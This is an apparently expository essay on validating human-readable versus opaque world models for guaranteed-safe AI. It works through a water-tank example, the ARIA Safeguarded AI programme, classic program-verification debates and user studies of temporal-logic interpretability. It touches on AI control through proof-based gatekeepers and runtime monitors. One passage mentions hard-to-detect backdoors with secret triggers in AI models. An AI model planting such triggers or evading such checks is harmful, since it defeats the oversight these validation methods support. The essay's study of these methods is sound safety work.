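# Whether Human-Readable World Models Are Easier to Validate

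## What it means to inspect a world model and to validate one

A world model is a description of how part of the world changes and responds to actions. People and AI systems use it to predict the results of an action. Engineers have built such models by hand for decades, for example to design aircraft controllers and forecast epidemics. AI researchers now also train neural networks on data to serve as world models, then use them to train and test other systems. Some AI safety proposals would rely on the world model even more, by requiring a program to prove, within the model, that an action is safe before an AI system may take it. If the model is wrong, an action proved safe could still cause harm. Several of the researchers behind these proposals therefore want the model written in a form that experts can read, such as rules, program code or causal diagrams, so that they can find its mistakes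 before anyone relies on it.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) explains that a flaw in a world model can spread to every system trained inside it and every certificate or decision that relies on it. Because this can happen unnoticed, the model has to be checked before it is used.

### A tank, a pump and a valve

Take a water tank that holds 1,000 litres. A pump fills it, a valve drains it, and a controller decides once a minute whether to run the pump. An engineer might model the tank in four rules:

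- While the pump runs, 20 litres enter each minute.
- While the valve is open, 30 litres leave each minute.
- The volume a minute from now is the volume now, plus what enters, minus what leaves, and never less than zero.
- Above 1,000 litres the tank overflows.

This model is explicit, or readable, meaning that it is written in statements whose meanings are given. The number 20 is the pump's flow in litres per minute, which anyone can measure with a bucket and a watch.

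A second engineer instead records the volume, the pump and the valve every minute for a year, and trains a small neural network to predict the next volume from the last hour's readings. The network has a few hundred parameters, numbers such as 0.317 that the training procedure adjusted until the predictions fitted the records. It may well predict better than the four rules, but no single parameter represents the pump, and nobody can check the value 0.317 by measuring something at the tank. An opaque model is one whose parameters, like these, have no stated meaning for a human reader.

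Inspectability is the degree to which a person can learn a model's content by examining its parts, and not only its outputs. The four rules are highly inspectable because a person can read their content directly. The tank network is much less so, because recovering even one fact from it takes a good deal of work. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria for when a network's internal activity contains a model of the world. Roughly, there must be a simple function, such as a linear one, that turns the network's activations into a simplified state of the world, and that state must not already be evident from the input data. (The paper leaves out the effects of actions, so its sense of "world model" is narrower than the one used here.) Using such a function as a probe, a researcher might find that some combination of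 activations in the tank network tracks the wear of the pump, which no sensor records. To learn whether the network's prediction depends on that combination, she would then have to alter those activations and observe the output.

Verification, as distinct from validation, means checking that a system or model meets a written specification. Suppose the specification is that a tank never overflows, and the controller switches the pump off whenever it reads 950 litres or more. If the reading is below 950, the volume can rise by at most 20 litres before the next reading, so it stays below 970. If the reading is 950 or above, the pump is off and the volume cannot rise. This proves, without any observation of a real tank, that a tank that starts below 970 litres never overflows.

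Validation means checking that a model represents the real situation well enough for its intended use. Suppose a technician has replaced the pump with one that delivers 60 litres a minute. If the reading is 949 litres, another minute of pumping now brings the total to 1,009, and the tank overflows even though the proof is still correct.

Whether an error matters depends on the model's intended use. The drain rule above is bad physics, since water leaves a full tank faster than a nearly empty one. This is harmless for preventing overflow, because the proof never relies on the valve, but it could matter a great deal for predicting when the tank will run dry. The person most likely to notice the error is a domain expert, someone who knows the modelled subject but need not know the modelling language, such as a plant operator, a physician or a grid engineer. The operator might have more trouble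 noticing that none of the four rules covers rain coming in through an open hatch. This is an error of omission, meaning that something that matters in the world is missing from the model, so the reader has no incorrect rule to spot.

Reading a model is only one way to validate it. In a query audit, the examiner looks only at the model's answers to chosen inputs, such as 990 litres with the pump on and the valve shut. In a history check, the examiner tests whether the model reproduces recorded past outcomes. Both work on the network as well as on the rules, so judging whether readability helps always means comparing what reading finds with what these easier checks would have found anyway. To measure how good any checker is, researchers can use a planted error, a mistake they put into a model on purpose. For example, they can change the 20 to a 2 and record whether the checker finds it.

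### Three things a reader may see

"Reading the model" can mean more than one activity. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a person may have of a program.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns input into output. For the tank, the algorithm is the balance of inflow and outflow. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. A programmer could code the tank's balance in many ways, and one version might slowly lose water by rounding each minute's inflow down to a whole number. In a real case from cosmology that Creel describes, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same model with two standard software packages and compared the results. The comparison exposed coding errors that the field had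 not known about, even though anyone with the source code could have read them.

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, on the hardware and data actually used. If the level sensor stuck at 400 litres on Tuesday, inspecting the algorithm or the code would not reveal it. Creel gives the example of a balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays flip bits in the computer and corrupt the data.

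A model can be transparent in one way and opaque in another, as Creel shows with neural networks. Given the weights and an input image, a patient person could trace every artificial neuron's response through a small network to the final classification, but would still not know why the network classified the image as it did or how much each neuron contributed. Climate models consist of code that people wrote, but over the years programmers add local fixes that make the model work for no principled reason. Each fix is readable, but together they can obscure which algorithm the program now carries out, so a model written in a readable language can still be hard to understand.

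All three kinds of knowledge are about the program. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers on AI sometimes use "transparency" for the computation and sometimes for the model it belongs to. The difference matters for validation because an engineer can know the tank program's algorithm, code and run history perfectly without knowing whether the pump delivers 20 litres.

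### Where the claim is made

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for readable world models. It proposes that AI systems in critical roles should carry a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier either proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or bounds the probability that it fails to. The AI system itself may be opaque, but the world model should ideally be "interpretable and understandable", because people must be able to trust that it is correct.

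Dalrymple and colleagues then rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The tank versions in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Level | What serves as the world model | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | A controller that learned by trial and error |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The neural network |
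| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by seeing whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made | A program that proposes many rule sets and ranks something like the engineer's four rules high among them |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human domain experts have fully audited | The four rules with probabilities attached, after the plant's staff have been through every line |
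| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physical laws | A flow model with a proof that ties it to fluid physics |
| 5 | None; the safety specification covers every possible world | A guarantee that holds whatever pump, valve and water do |

Only level 3 depends on human readers. A probabilistic causal model consists of a set of variables, the direct influences among them, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its causes. Unlike a table of correlations, such a model can be used to predict the effects of interventions. Suppose the tank's operator usually shuts the valve when the water is low. A shut valve is then correlated with low water in the records, and a careless learner could conclude that shutting the valve lowers the water. A causal model has an arrow from the valve to the outflow and another from the water level to the operator's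 decision, and an expert can inspect and challenge each arrow.

Level 3 also allows a distribution over several such models. For example, one might contain a worn pump and another a slow leak, each with its own weight. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write these models as probabilistic programs, which might be readable by default because the language models learned from code that people wrote. They place the resulting models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far someone audits them. An audit can therefore move a model from Level 2 to Level 3 even if the model itself stays the same. The definition of Level 3 requires models to be "fully audited by human domain experts" but does not specify when an audit is full or what share of the errors it should catch. The ranking also assumes that each approach succeeds, so it is not evidence that audits succeed.

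Many world models will have to include people, and the paper calls it dubious to presuppose a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. It adds that in some cases there may be "a fundamental trade-off" between the two. It proposes letting the model leave some things unspecified. The tank model, for example, need not predict when the operator will open the valve. It can allow that she may open it at any minute, and the controller must then be safe in every case. This keeps the model short and readable but makes it less precise, and a model that leaves too much unspecified will rule out useful actions along with dangerous ones.

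Another objection is that the world is too complex for any sufficiently accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the objection applies to every safety method, because any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a sound defence, since a developer who relies on testing also assumes that the tests resemble the conditions of use, and seldom writes that assumption down in full. But it shows only that readable models are no worse than the alternatives in this respect. They are an improvement only if somebody reads the explicit assumptions and notices the false ones.

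A formula in a footnote of the paper shows how much the safety guarantee depends on validation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, and a proof shows that the system is safe within the model for n steps, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, with one step a minute, a day is 1,440 steps. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety for a day is above 99.8%. If ε is one in a thousand, it falls to about 24%. The proof is the same in both cases, and the value of ε has to come from validation.

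Dalrymple, one of the paper's lead authors, was meanwhile turning the idea into a funded programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original programme thesis, describes a "gatekeeper" that allows an AI system to be used only if there is a proof that the risk stays within a bound. Because trust in the system ultimately rests on the mathematical models behind the proof, Dalrymple infers that teams of humans must audit those models and that the modelling language must be one that humans understand.

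The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were gaining the needed skills faster than he had expected, so there was much less reason to pay a dedicated team to train special ones. The second version of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from that work into tools for modelling and proof. This change increases the need for human readers. AI systems can now search for very long proofs, and a small trusted program can check each one, so nobody has to read the proof. But the program does not check whether the theorem was the right one to prove. In Ammann's words, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans must understand and audit with care.

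Ammann's thesis lists auditing among the capabilities still to be developed, with tools that would show the auditor edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, Ammann accepts that auditors may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. This is a considerably weaker standard, since a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about the system it describes.

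### The argument in four premises

Written out as an argument, the claim that readable world models are easier to validate needs four premises.

1. The parts of a readable model have meanings that a person can check. "20 litres enter each minute" passes. A line that multiplies the outflow by 0.83, because the totals came out better that way, is just as easy to read and gives the checker nothing to go and look at.
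2. Experts who read the parts find the errors. An operator who skims the drain rule and nods has read it and validated nothing. Errors of omission strain this premise most, and some faults may lie beyond any reader in principle.
3. Checking the parts carries over to the whole. Engineers divide large models into modules, parts with defined inputs and outputs that they can check separately. The tank could be one module and the pipe below it another. Each may be right by itself, but when the pipe is full the valve drains less than 30 litres, and a reviewer who sees only one module may never think of it.
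4. All this costs less than reaching equal confidence in an opaque model. The experts' hours count here, and so do the query audits and history checks that the same money would have bought.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that the work of developing specifications and verification methods can be spread over many AI systems, whereas a developer has to repeat a full set of tests for each new one. They also point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so it may be easier to build a readable world model than a readable decision-maker. The chess example gives the premise limited support, because it compares a readable world model with a readable policy, and the premise needs a comparison between readable and opaque world models. Chess also differs from power grids and epidemics in that people invented its rules and wrote them down. The paper treats the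 matter as an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain.

The premises can be true to different degrees. If experts find half the errors in a readable model, they are well worth paying when the best query audit of an opaque model finds a third, but a waste of money when it finds nine tenths. So evidence that readers miss or catch errors does not settle the matter.

### The rival view

Critics of the whole approach argue that a readable model with a proof attached only moves the problem of ensuring reliability to the validation step, where it is as hard as before.

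Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world, so any guarantee about the world depends on how well the symbols represent it. His main example is the lander that brought the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to make sure that bugs would not cause the onboard software to fail, but the tool did not guarantee anything about the descent, the hardware or the mission. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk, so even a perfect proof about the software would not reduce the other 80%.

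His second objection is that nobody can yet write the models that the serious cases would need. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body over years. In 2022 the leading work simulated one minimal cell, of two billion atoms, for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, puts the gap at something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The objection is strong against one task that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, screening any DNA sequence for its risk of harm. It mostly doesn't apply to another, building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, because that doesn't require simulating a body.

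*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the paper's co-authors, agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. It then distinguishes accuracy from exactness. The tank model can put the inflow at no more than 50 litres instead of exactly 20, and the overflow proof still holds, because a reading below 950 plus 50 litres stays below 1,000. Somebody still has to establish that the inflow never exceeds 50 litres, which would be false with the 60-litre pump, but an operator can check that limit more easily than an exact figure of 20. The defence also proposes a monitor that compares readings with predictions while the system runs, and hands control to a more cautious backup when they disagree. With the new pump in place, such a monitor could raise the alarm at 300 litres, long before the tank was full.

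These are good engineering answers to Dickson, but neither requires a model that people can read. A neural network can also output a range instead of a single number, and a monitor can compare the network's predictions with sensor readings just as well. The only reply in the defence that depends on readability is that the models should be open to human audit "rather than black boxes". On that point, the two sides disagree about how many of a model's errors people find when they read it, which experiments can measure.

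## What reading a model can show in principle, and what it cannot

Part of this disagreement can be settled without an experiment. A reader can easily see some errors in a model that no record of the past would reveal, while other errors show up in the record but can't be seen by reading the model. The water tank example can include one of each.

### A power cut and a leak

Suppose the engineer adds a fifth rule to the tank model: when the power fails, the pump stops and the valve shuts. The plant relies on the tank as a reserve during power cuts. But the real valve has a spring that pushes it open when the power fails, and 900 litres would drain out in half an hour.

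The power never failed during the year of records, so checking the model against them cannot test its rule for power failures. The model would pass just as well with the opposite rule. The plant operator, who has seen the spring, needs only a few seconds to read the rule and object.

A query audit could catch the error too, if the examiner thought to ask about a power cut. When she reads the rules, she doesn't have to think of it herself, because they list the conditions that the model distinguishes. She cannot test a power cut on the neural network, which has no input for the power supply. She also cannot test every possible input. The network takes an hour of readings, and with volumes to the nearest litre and two positions each for the pump and the valve, there are about 10²¹⁶ possible inputs. Sabotage makes errors even harder to find. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that someone can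 build a backdoor into an AI model, a hidden response to a secret trigger, that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A reader would notice "at exactly 613 litres, report 400" among five rules in plain English, but might miss it among a million.

After the operator objects, the engineer changes one word in the rule. To correct the network, he would need a new input and records of power cuts, which he doesn't have. Retraining could also change every parameter, so he would have to repeat all the old tests. But a one-word repair takes little work only if little else depends on the rule. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) point out in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that changing a single line can wreck a large program in ways nobody predicted.

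Suppose the tank has a crack near the floor that leaks 2 litres a minute. No rule mentions the crack, but the rules about the pump and the valve are still true, so the operator can read the model line by line and agree with all of it. The history check reveals the leak almost at once. Over an hour with the pump off and the valve shut, the model predicts no change, but the recorded volume drops by 120 litres. The network was trained on those records, so its predictions would have accounted for the leak without anyone knowing about it. If the crack were instead near the rim, above any level the water reached that year, neither the rules nor the records would reveal it.

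An engineer can turn some errors of omission into wrong statements by writing down which parts of the model he assumes are complete. If he adds "water leaves only through the valve", the operator who mops the floor can dispute that line. This takes little effort and works well for whatever the engineer thought to declare complete. It doesn't expose the omission of rain coming in through the hatch unless he also wrote a line about how water gets in.

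### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for. Brian Cantwell Smith opens *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with this episode and asks whether proving the system correct would have prevented the false alarm.

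Smith's answer is no, for a reason that applies to every such proof. Designers start with a model of the situation and use its terms to write both a specification of the right behaviour and a program. The proof shows that any system that obeys the program meets the specification. Because it compares two descriptions based on the same model, Smith would rather call it a proof of "relative consistency" than of correctness. If the model leaves out the moon, the specification and the program do too, and the proof still succeeds. A simulation would not have helped either, because its programmers would have worked from the same model. Smith thinks there is no theory of the relation between the model and the world.

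He also explains why omissions are so hard to rule out. A buyer drafting a contract for a refrigerator might specify the temperature, wattage, cost and volume, but not think to add that it must not weigh a ton or fling projectiles when someone opens the door. Common sense covers such things between people, and no list could include them all. A model also has to leave out nearly everything to be useful. A model for dosing a drug, for example, can ignore the patient's taste in music. Looking for omissions is harder than checking a finite list of statements for errors, because the reader has to pick out the few omissions that matter from an unlimited number.

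Smith's argument is about proofs, and it needs changing before it applies to readers, who, unlike proofs, can bring in knowledge from outside the model. An astronomer with a list of the objects that the radar was meant to tell apart might well have asked about the moon. Smith values the work that goes into a proof because it forces designers to spell out their model, and he notes that the attempt exposes many simple bugs. This supports explicit models, even though Smith criticises what people do with them. Ladkin, who wrote a critical reply to the essay, calls its conclusion about verification "drastic". The conclusion does go further than it needs to, because a proof that removes one cause of failure is worth having even when others remain.

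The philosopher James Fetzer argues in *Program Verification* (1988) that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. A program running on a machine, he says, is part of a causal process, so people can learn how it behaves only by observing it. He concludes that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

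Verification researchers answered angrily. One letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, complains that they had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, similarly replies that the argument works only against someone who thinks a proof makes testing unnecessary. Paulson asked a colleague, Gerwin Klein, what there was left to test in seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that covers all its functions. Klein's list includes code that the proof assumes is correct, how long operations take, and whether the kernel's interface is what its designers intended. Researchers found bugs in CompCert, a C compiler with a partial proof, in the parts the proof did not cover. The proofs seem to have worked, and the remaining problems are where Smith would expect them, at the limits of what was formalised.

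In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute and agreed that there is a gap between a model and the real system, but he considered it ordinary. All applied mathematics proves theorems about a model and relies on evidence that the model fits, and people have good evidence about computers because they built them. Barwise was more worried about a program's environment. He wrote that many so-called bugs in released software are situations nobody anticipated, and that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a program's users and surroundings. The best reply to Fetzer is therefore strong for the chip and the code but much weaker for their surroundings, which are what a world model describes.

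### Short rules with long consequences

A reader can also understand every statement in a model without knowing what follows from them. Smith gives the example of a one-line specification: given a number C, produce numbers A and B whose product is C. The person writing it wants factors, such as 2 and 7 for 14, but a program that always returns 1 and C also meets the specification. If the writer then rules out the number 1, a program that returns −1 and −14 still meets it.

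The tank has a problem of this kind. Under the fourth rule, the tank overflows above 1,000 litres, but no rule subtracts the spilled water from the volume. If the pump runs for ten hours into an empty tank with the valve shut, a program that follows the rules exactly will put 12,000 litres into a 1,000-litre tank. Each rule is fine when read alone, so many careful readers will miss the fault, but anyone who runs the model for ten simulated hours will notice it.

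Being short and readable doesn't by itself make a model predictable. De Millo and colleagues cite a result that Albert Meyer presented in a lecture. It concerns a computer that could decide which formulas are true in a simple set of logical formulas, none longer than a thousand bits. Even with components the size of a proton, the computer would have to fill the observable universe. The result applies to a machine that must handle every formula in the set. Engineers can stick to models whose consequences they can work out, such as the tank, whose overflow proof took two sentences.

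These limits are a reason to run a readable model as well as read it. Software can search for odd consequences and show them to the operator, who may never have thought about ten hours of pumping but can see immediately that 12,000 litres is absurd. The limits are not a reason to prefer an opaque model, because its consequences are no easier to foresee.

### Models too long to read

De Millo and colleagues objected to proofs of programs for a different reason, which was that nobody would read them. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues discuss it, referees check the draft, and others restate the result and use it in their own work, not just because a proof exists. This process exposes errors, though it can take years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Proofs about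 programs get none of this attention because they are long and dull, and each is about a different program. "Nobody is ever going to read it," they wrote of one such proof, and they concluded that program verification is bound to fail.

This was wrong as a forecast about proofs. The essay dismisses fully automatic verifiers as out of the question, but a small program can now check a proof that no person will ever read. Another of its arguments has held up better. What people want from a program starts out as an informal idea, and the program is formal, so someone has to translate the idea into formal terms, and that translation cannot itself be formal. A practitioner with ten years in statistical software agreed in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), which divides software errors into bugs in the program and errors in the specification. The practitioner could not recall one occasion on which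 a proof would have been useful.

Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, faced the same difficulty. In 2000 he and a colleague proved that part of the code behind a later four-colour proof matched its specification, and then had to ask whether the specification was correct. They answered this by formalising the proof of the whole theorem, which they could do because the specification had to match other mathematics. An engineer can't use a proof in this way to check that the pump delivers 20 litres, because the specification has to match a physical pump.

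The essay on social processes gives reasons both for and against expecting people to check a readable world model. Operators will informally debate a statement like "The valve shuts when the power fails", but they can't be expected to do the same with a formal proof or a table of network weights. However, the essay also argues that an idea must first be simple to get people's attention, and real specifications are seldom simple. In 1979 the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and informal discussion is unlikely to cover them all.

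Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in the 1970s by reducing it to more than a thousand cases that only a computer could work through. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what a proof is. According to his argument, as summarised in *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017), a traditional proof convinces people, can be fully formalised, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and check it. The four-colour proof is not surveyable, because the calculations would take a person more than a lifetime. Trust in it rests partly on trust in a machine, which comes from experience, so Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the theorem partly by experiment.

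Several philosophers objected. Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with checking it, since a student who can't follow a proof has no grounds for calling it a new kind of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that calculation by hand is partly empirical too. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that a theorem proved by computer rests partly on experience, but thought a computer's report of a proof could deserve more trust than a person's. Appel recalled that when Haken's son presented the result at Berkeley, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while younger listeners could not trust 700 pages of hand calculation.

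Expert readers may be unable to fully verify a text even when it was written for them and they have a definite standard of correctness to apply. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest possible. According to Science (2005), twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and then told the editor that they were only "99 percent" certain it was correct.

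Mathematicians have since got round the problem by having a computer check every step of a formal proof. Hales's proof and the four-colour proof have both passed such a check. A world model that is too long to survey can't be validated this way, because a program can check whether its statements contradict one another but not whether the valve has a spring. Teller's objection does not help here either, since validation depends on the checking. If no one can read the whole model, confidence in it has to come from testing it, as it would for an opaque model.

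Secco and Pereira borrow O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, which means being able to check each step, and global surveyability, which means being able to grasp why the steps together are enough. The operator who agreed with every rule about the leaking tank had surveyed the rules locally. To notice the leak, she would also have needed a global view of everything that moves water in or out. A team can split up the local work, with a hundred people checking ten rules each, but then nobody has a view of the whole.

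### How many errors remain

If error and detection rates stay the same, a longer model has more errors left after review. Suppose a model has 1,000 statements, 2% of them are wrong, and a reader finds 60% of the wrong ones. Both percentages are made up for illustration, though experiments with human readers have measured real detection rates. The reader finds 12 of the 20 errors and leaves 8. A second reader who finds 60% of those leaves 3.2 on average. At the same rates, a model with a million statements has 20,000 errors, and two readers leave 3,200.

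If a model contains E errors and each of k readers independently finds a share d of them, an average of E × (1 − d)ᵏ errors remain. By this formula, the expected number of remaining errors falls below one with four readers for the small model and eleven for the large one. The number of readers needed grows slowly with the size of the model, but each of the eleven has to read a million statements.

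The formula assumes that readers miss errors independently, which is doubtful. Suppose half the errors are easy and a reader finds 90% of them, and the other half are hard and a reader finds 30%. The average is still 60%, and one reader still leaves 8 errors out of 20. But two readers now leave 5, and eleven readers of the large model leave about 200, where the formula predicts fewer than one. If nobody in the field would recognise some errors because all the textbooks contain them, more readers from that field won't help find them.

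Two readers can estimate how many errors a model contains by comparing the errors they find. If each finds 12 errors and about 7 are on both lists, the second reader caught about 60% of what the first one found. Assuming that she caught 60% of all the errors, there are about 20 in total. This estimate is too low if both readers tend to miss the same errors. For example, if both find the same 12 easy errors and miss the same 8 hard ones, the estimated total is 12, which wrongly implies that they have found every error.

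The count also leaves out errors of omission, because the 2% covers only statements that are in the model. It gives a misprint in a rule no one uses the same weight as a wrong figure for the pump.

Testing can bound a model's failure rate, and the bound does not depend on the model's size. A model that errs in one trial out of a thousand has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of getting through 3,000 random trials without an error. So if a model passes 3,000 random trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. This holds whether the model is five rules, a million rules or a neural network, and the tester does not need to understand it.

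The figure does require that the trials are independent, that somebody can recognise a failure, and that the trials come from the same conditions as later use. The last requirement is the hardest to meet. If the power fails for one hour in ten years, a power cut takes up about one minute in 88,000, and 3,000 random minutes will almost certainly miss it. If the tester draws the minutes from a year without power cuts, no number of trials will include one. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. One may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, where "probably" means with about 63% confidence; 95% confidence would take three million miles without a failure. They add that people may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, in which case the test miles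 would no longer match the conditions of use.

The best argument in principle for reading a model is that a reader can check rules about conditions that a random sample of trials left out. Such rules are as easy to read as any others. Dalrymple and colleagues support the use of explicit theory with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and after engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. An explicit theory can apply to a bridge that nobody has built yet. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of theory from that of better materials and inspection, and De Millo and colleagues use bridges to argue the opposite, that people trust the equations for stress because they see bridges that stand.

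### From errors to a guarantee

These figures relate to safety through the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, where ε is the world model's chance of error per step and n is the number of steps. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

So a model that has passed 3,000 trials supports only a 37% guarantee for 1,000 minutes, or less than 17 hours, of running the tank. To get 99% for the same period, ε has to be about one in 100,000, and establishing that with 95% confidence takes some 300,000 trials without a failure.

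The formula multiplies the probabilities of being right at each step, each of which is at least 1 − ε. This requires the chance of an error at the next step to stay at or below ε however long the model has been right so far. An average error rate of 0.1% per minute doesn't guarantee this. The average is the same whether one run in a thousand is wrong throughout and the rest are perfect, which leaves 99.9% of runs free of error, or every 1,000-minute run contains exactly one error at a random minute, which leaves no run free of error.

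The bound is also pessimistic because it counts every error in the model as a possible accident. The tank's drain rule is wrong nearly all the time, but its errors have never affected the overflow proof. The term ε should include only the chance of an error in a part of the model that the proof depends on.

A reader cannot work out ε from the number of wrong statements left in a model without knowing how often each one applies, because ε is an error rate per step. Random trials account for this automatically, since rules that apply often are tested often, but a reader has to rely on knowledge of the plant. If the only error left is in the power rule, ε averages about one in 88,000 over ten years but is 1 during a power cut. Three thousand errors in rules about scrapped equipment add nothing to ε, while a single error in the pump's flow rate can make the model wrong every minute that the pump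 runs.

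## Experiments in which people check readable rules

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. Roboticists use it to specify which movements a robot may make, and they often call these specifications interpretable because every symbol and number in a formula has a stated meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this claim with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work with formal logic.

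One formula that they quote from the robotics literature has the form "(A and B) or (not A and C)", where:

- A is G[470,491] (z < 1.69)
- B is G[473,490] (v ≥ 3.31)
- C is F[473,491] (y < 10.54)

G means "at every moment in the interval" and F means "at some moment in the interval". The formula means that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, v must be at least 3.31 from time 473 to time 490. If z does not stay below 1.69, y must drop below 10.54 at least once between times 473 and 491. Most people could learn to translate the formula this way in a few minutes, but it is harder to tell whether a robot that obeys it will avoid trouble.

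Participants judged whether formulas guaranteed a win in a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding the red team, whose players never move. Each case consisted of a map and a formula, and the formula was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win. For example, "reach the flag within 30 steps and be home within 60" would be invalid because it allows a plan that runs straight into a red player, even though it also allows many winning plans. Participants chose among three answers: valid, invalid because no plan can satisfy the formula, or invalid because blue can satisfy it and still lose. Each person judged 30 cases and earned 67 cents for every correct answer.

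Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%, but half of the formulas were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Siu and colleagues showed participants some cases as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but neither the format nor the length of the formula, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, significantly affected their accuracy. They probably had more trouble working out what the conditions allow in combination than reading the notation. The same difficulty arises with the tank rules that put 12,000 litres into a 1,000-litre tank.

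People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.28, or about 8% of the variation in ranks. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong, so a developer could not use their confidence to decide which of their verdicts to trust.

Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic is interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors. In some newer studies, other people rate specifications. For *SpecSyn* (2026), a system in which a language model writes formal specifications for programs, 17 participants rated 70 pairs of code and specification, and scored the system's specifications about as highly as the reference ones. These ratings measure how good a specification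 seems to a reader, which is weak evidence about errors if readers feel as sure of their wrong verdicts as of their right ones.

### Asking people to show their work

A follow-up from the same laboratory, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people do better when they have to construct examples. The researchers recruited 55 adults for a similar grid game. Each participant judged ten cases with formulas of 43 to 97 symbols, this time choosing only between valid and invalid.

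A control group answered without having to draw any paths. Participants in the other two groups had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the formula before answering "valid", or one losing path that satisfied it before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked each path and rejected any that broke the formula.

Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The control group scored 62%, the group that drew paths without feedback 66%, and the group that also got feedback 67%. These differences were not significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but a large benefit is unlikely, at least within a single session.

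The paths participants drew may explain why drawing them didn't help more. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the formula they were supposed to satisfy. When a formula was invalid, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than participants who correctly rejected it. So some people understood the formula but still approved it, because they had drawn three winning paths and never thought of a losing one. Others correctly rejected it, but because of a path that the formula didn't allow. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

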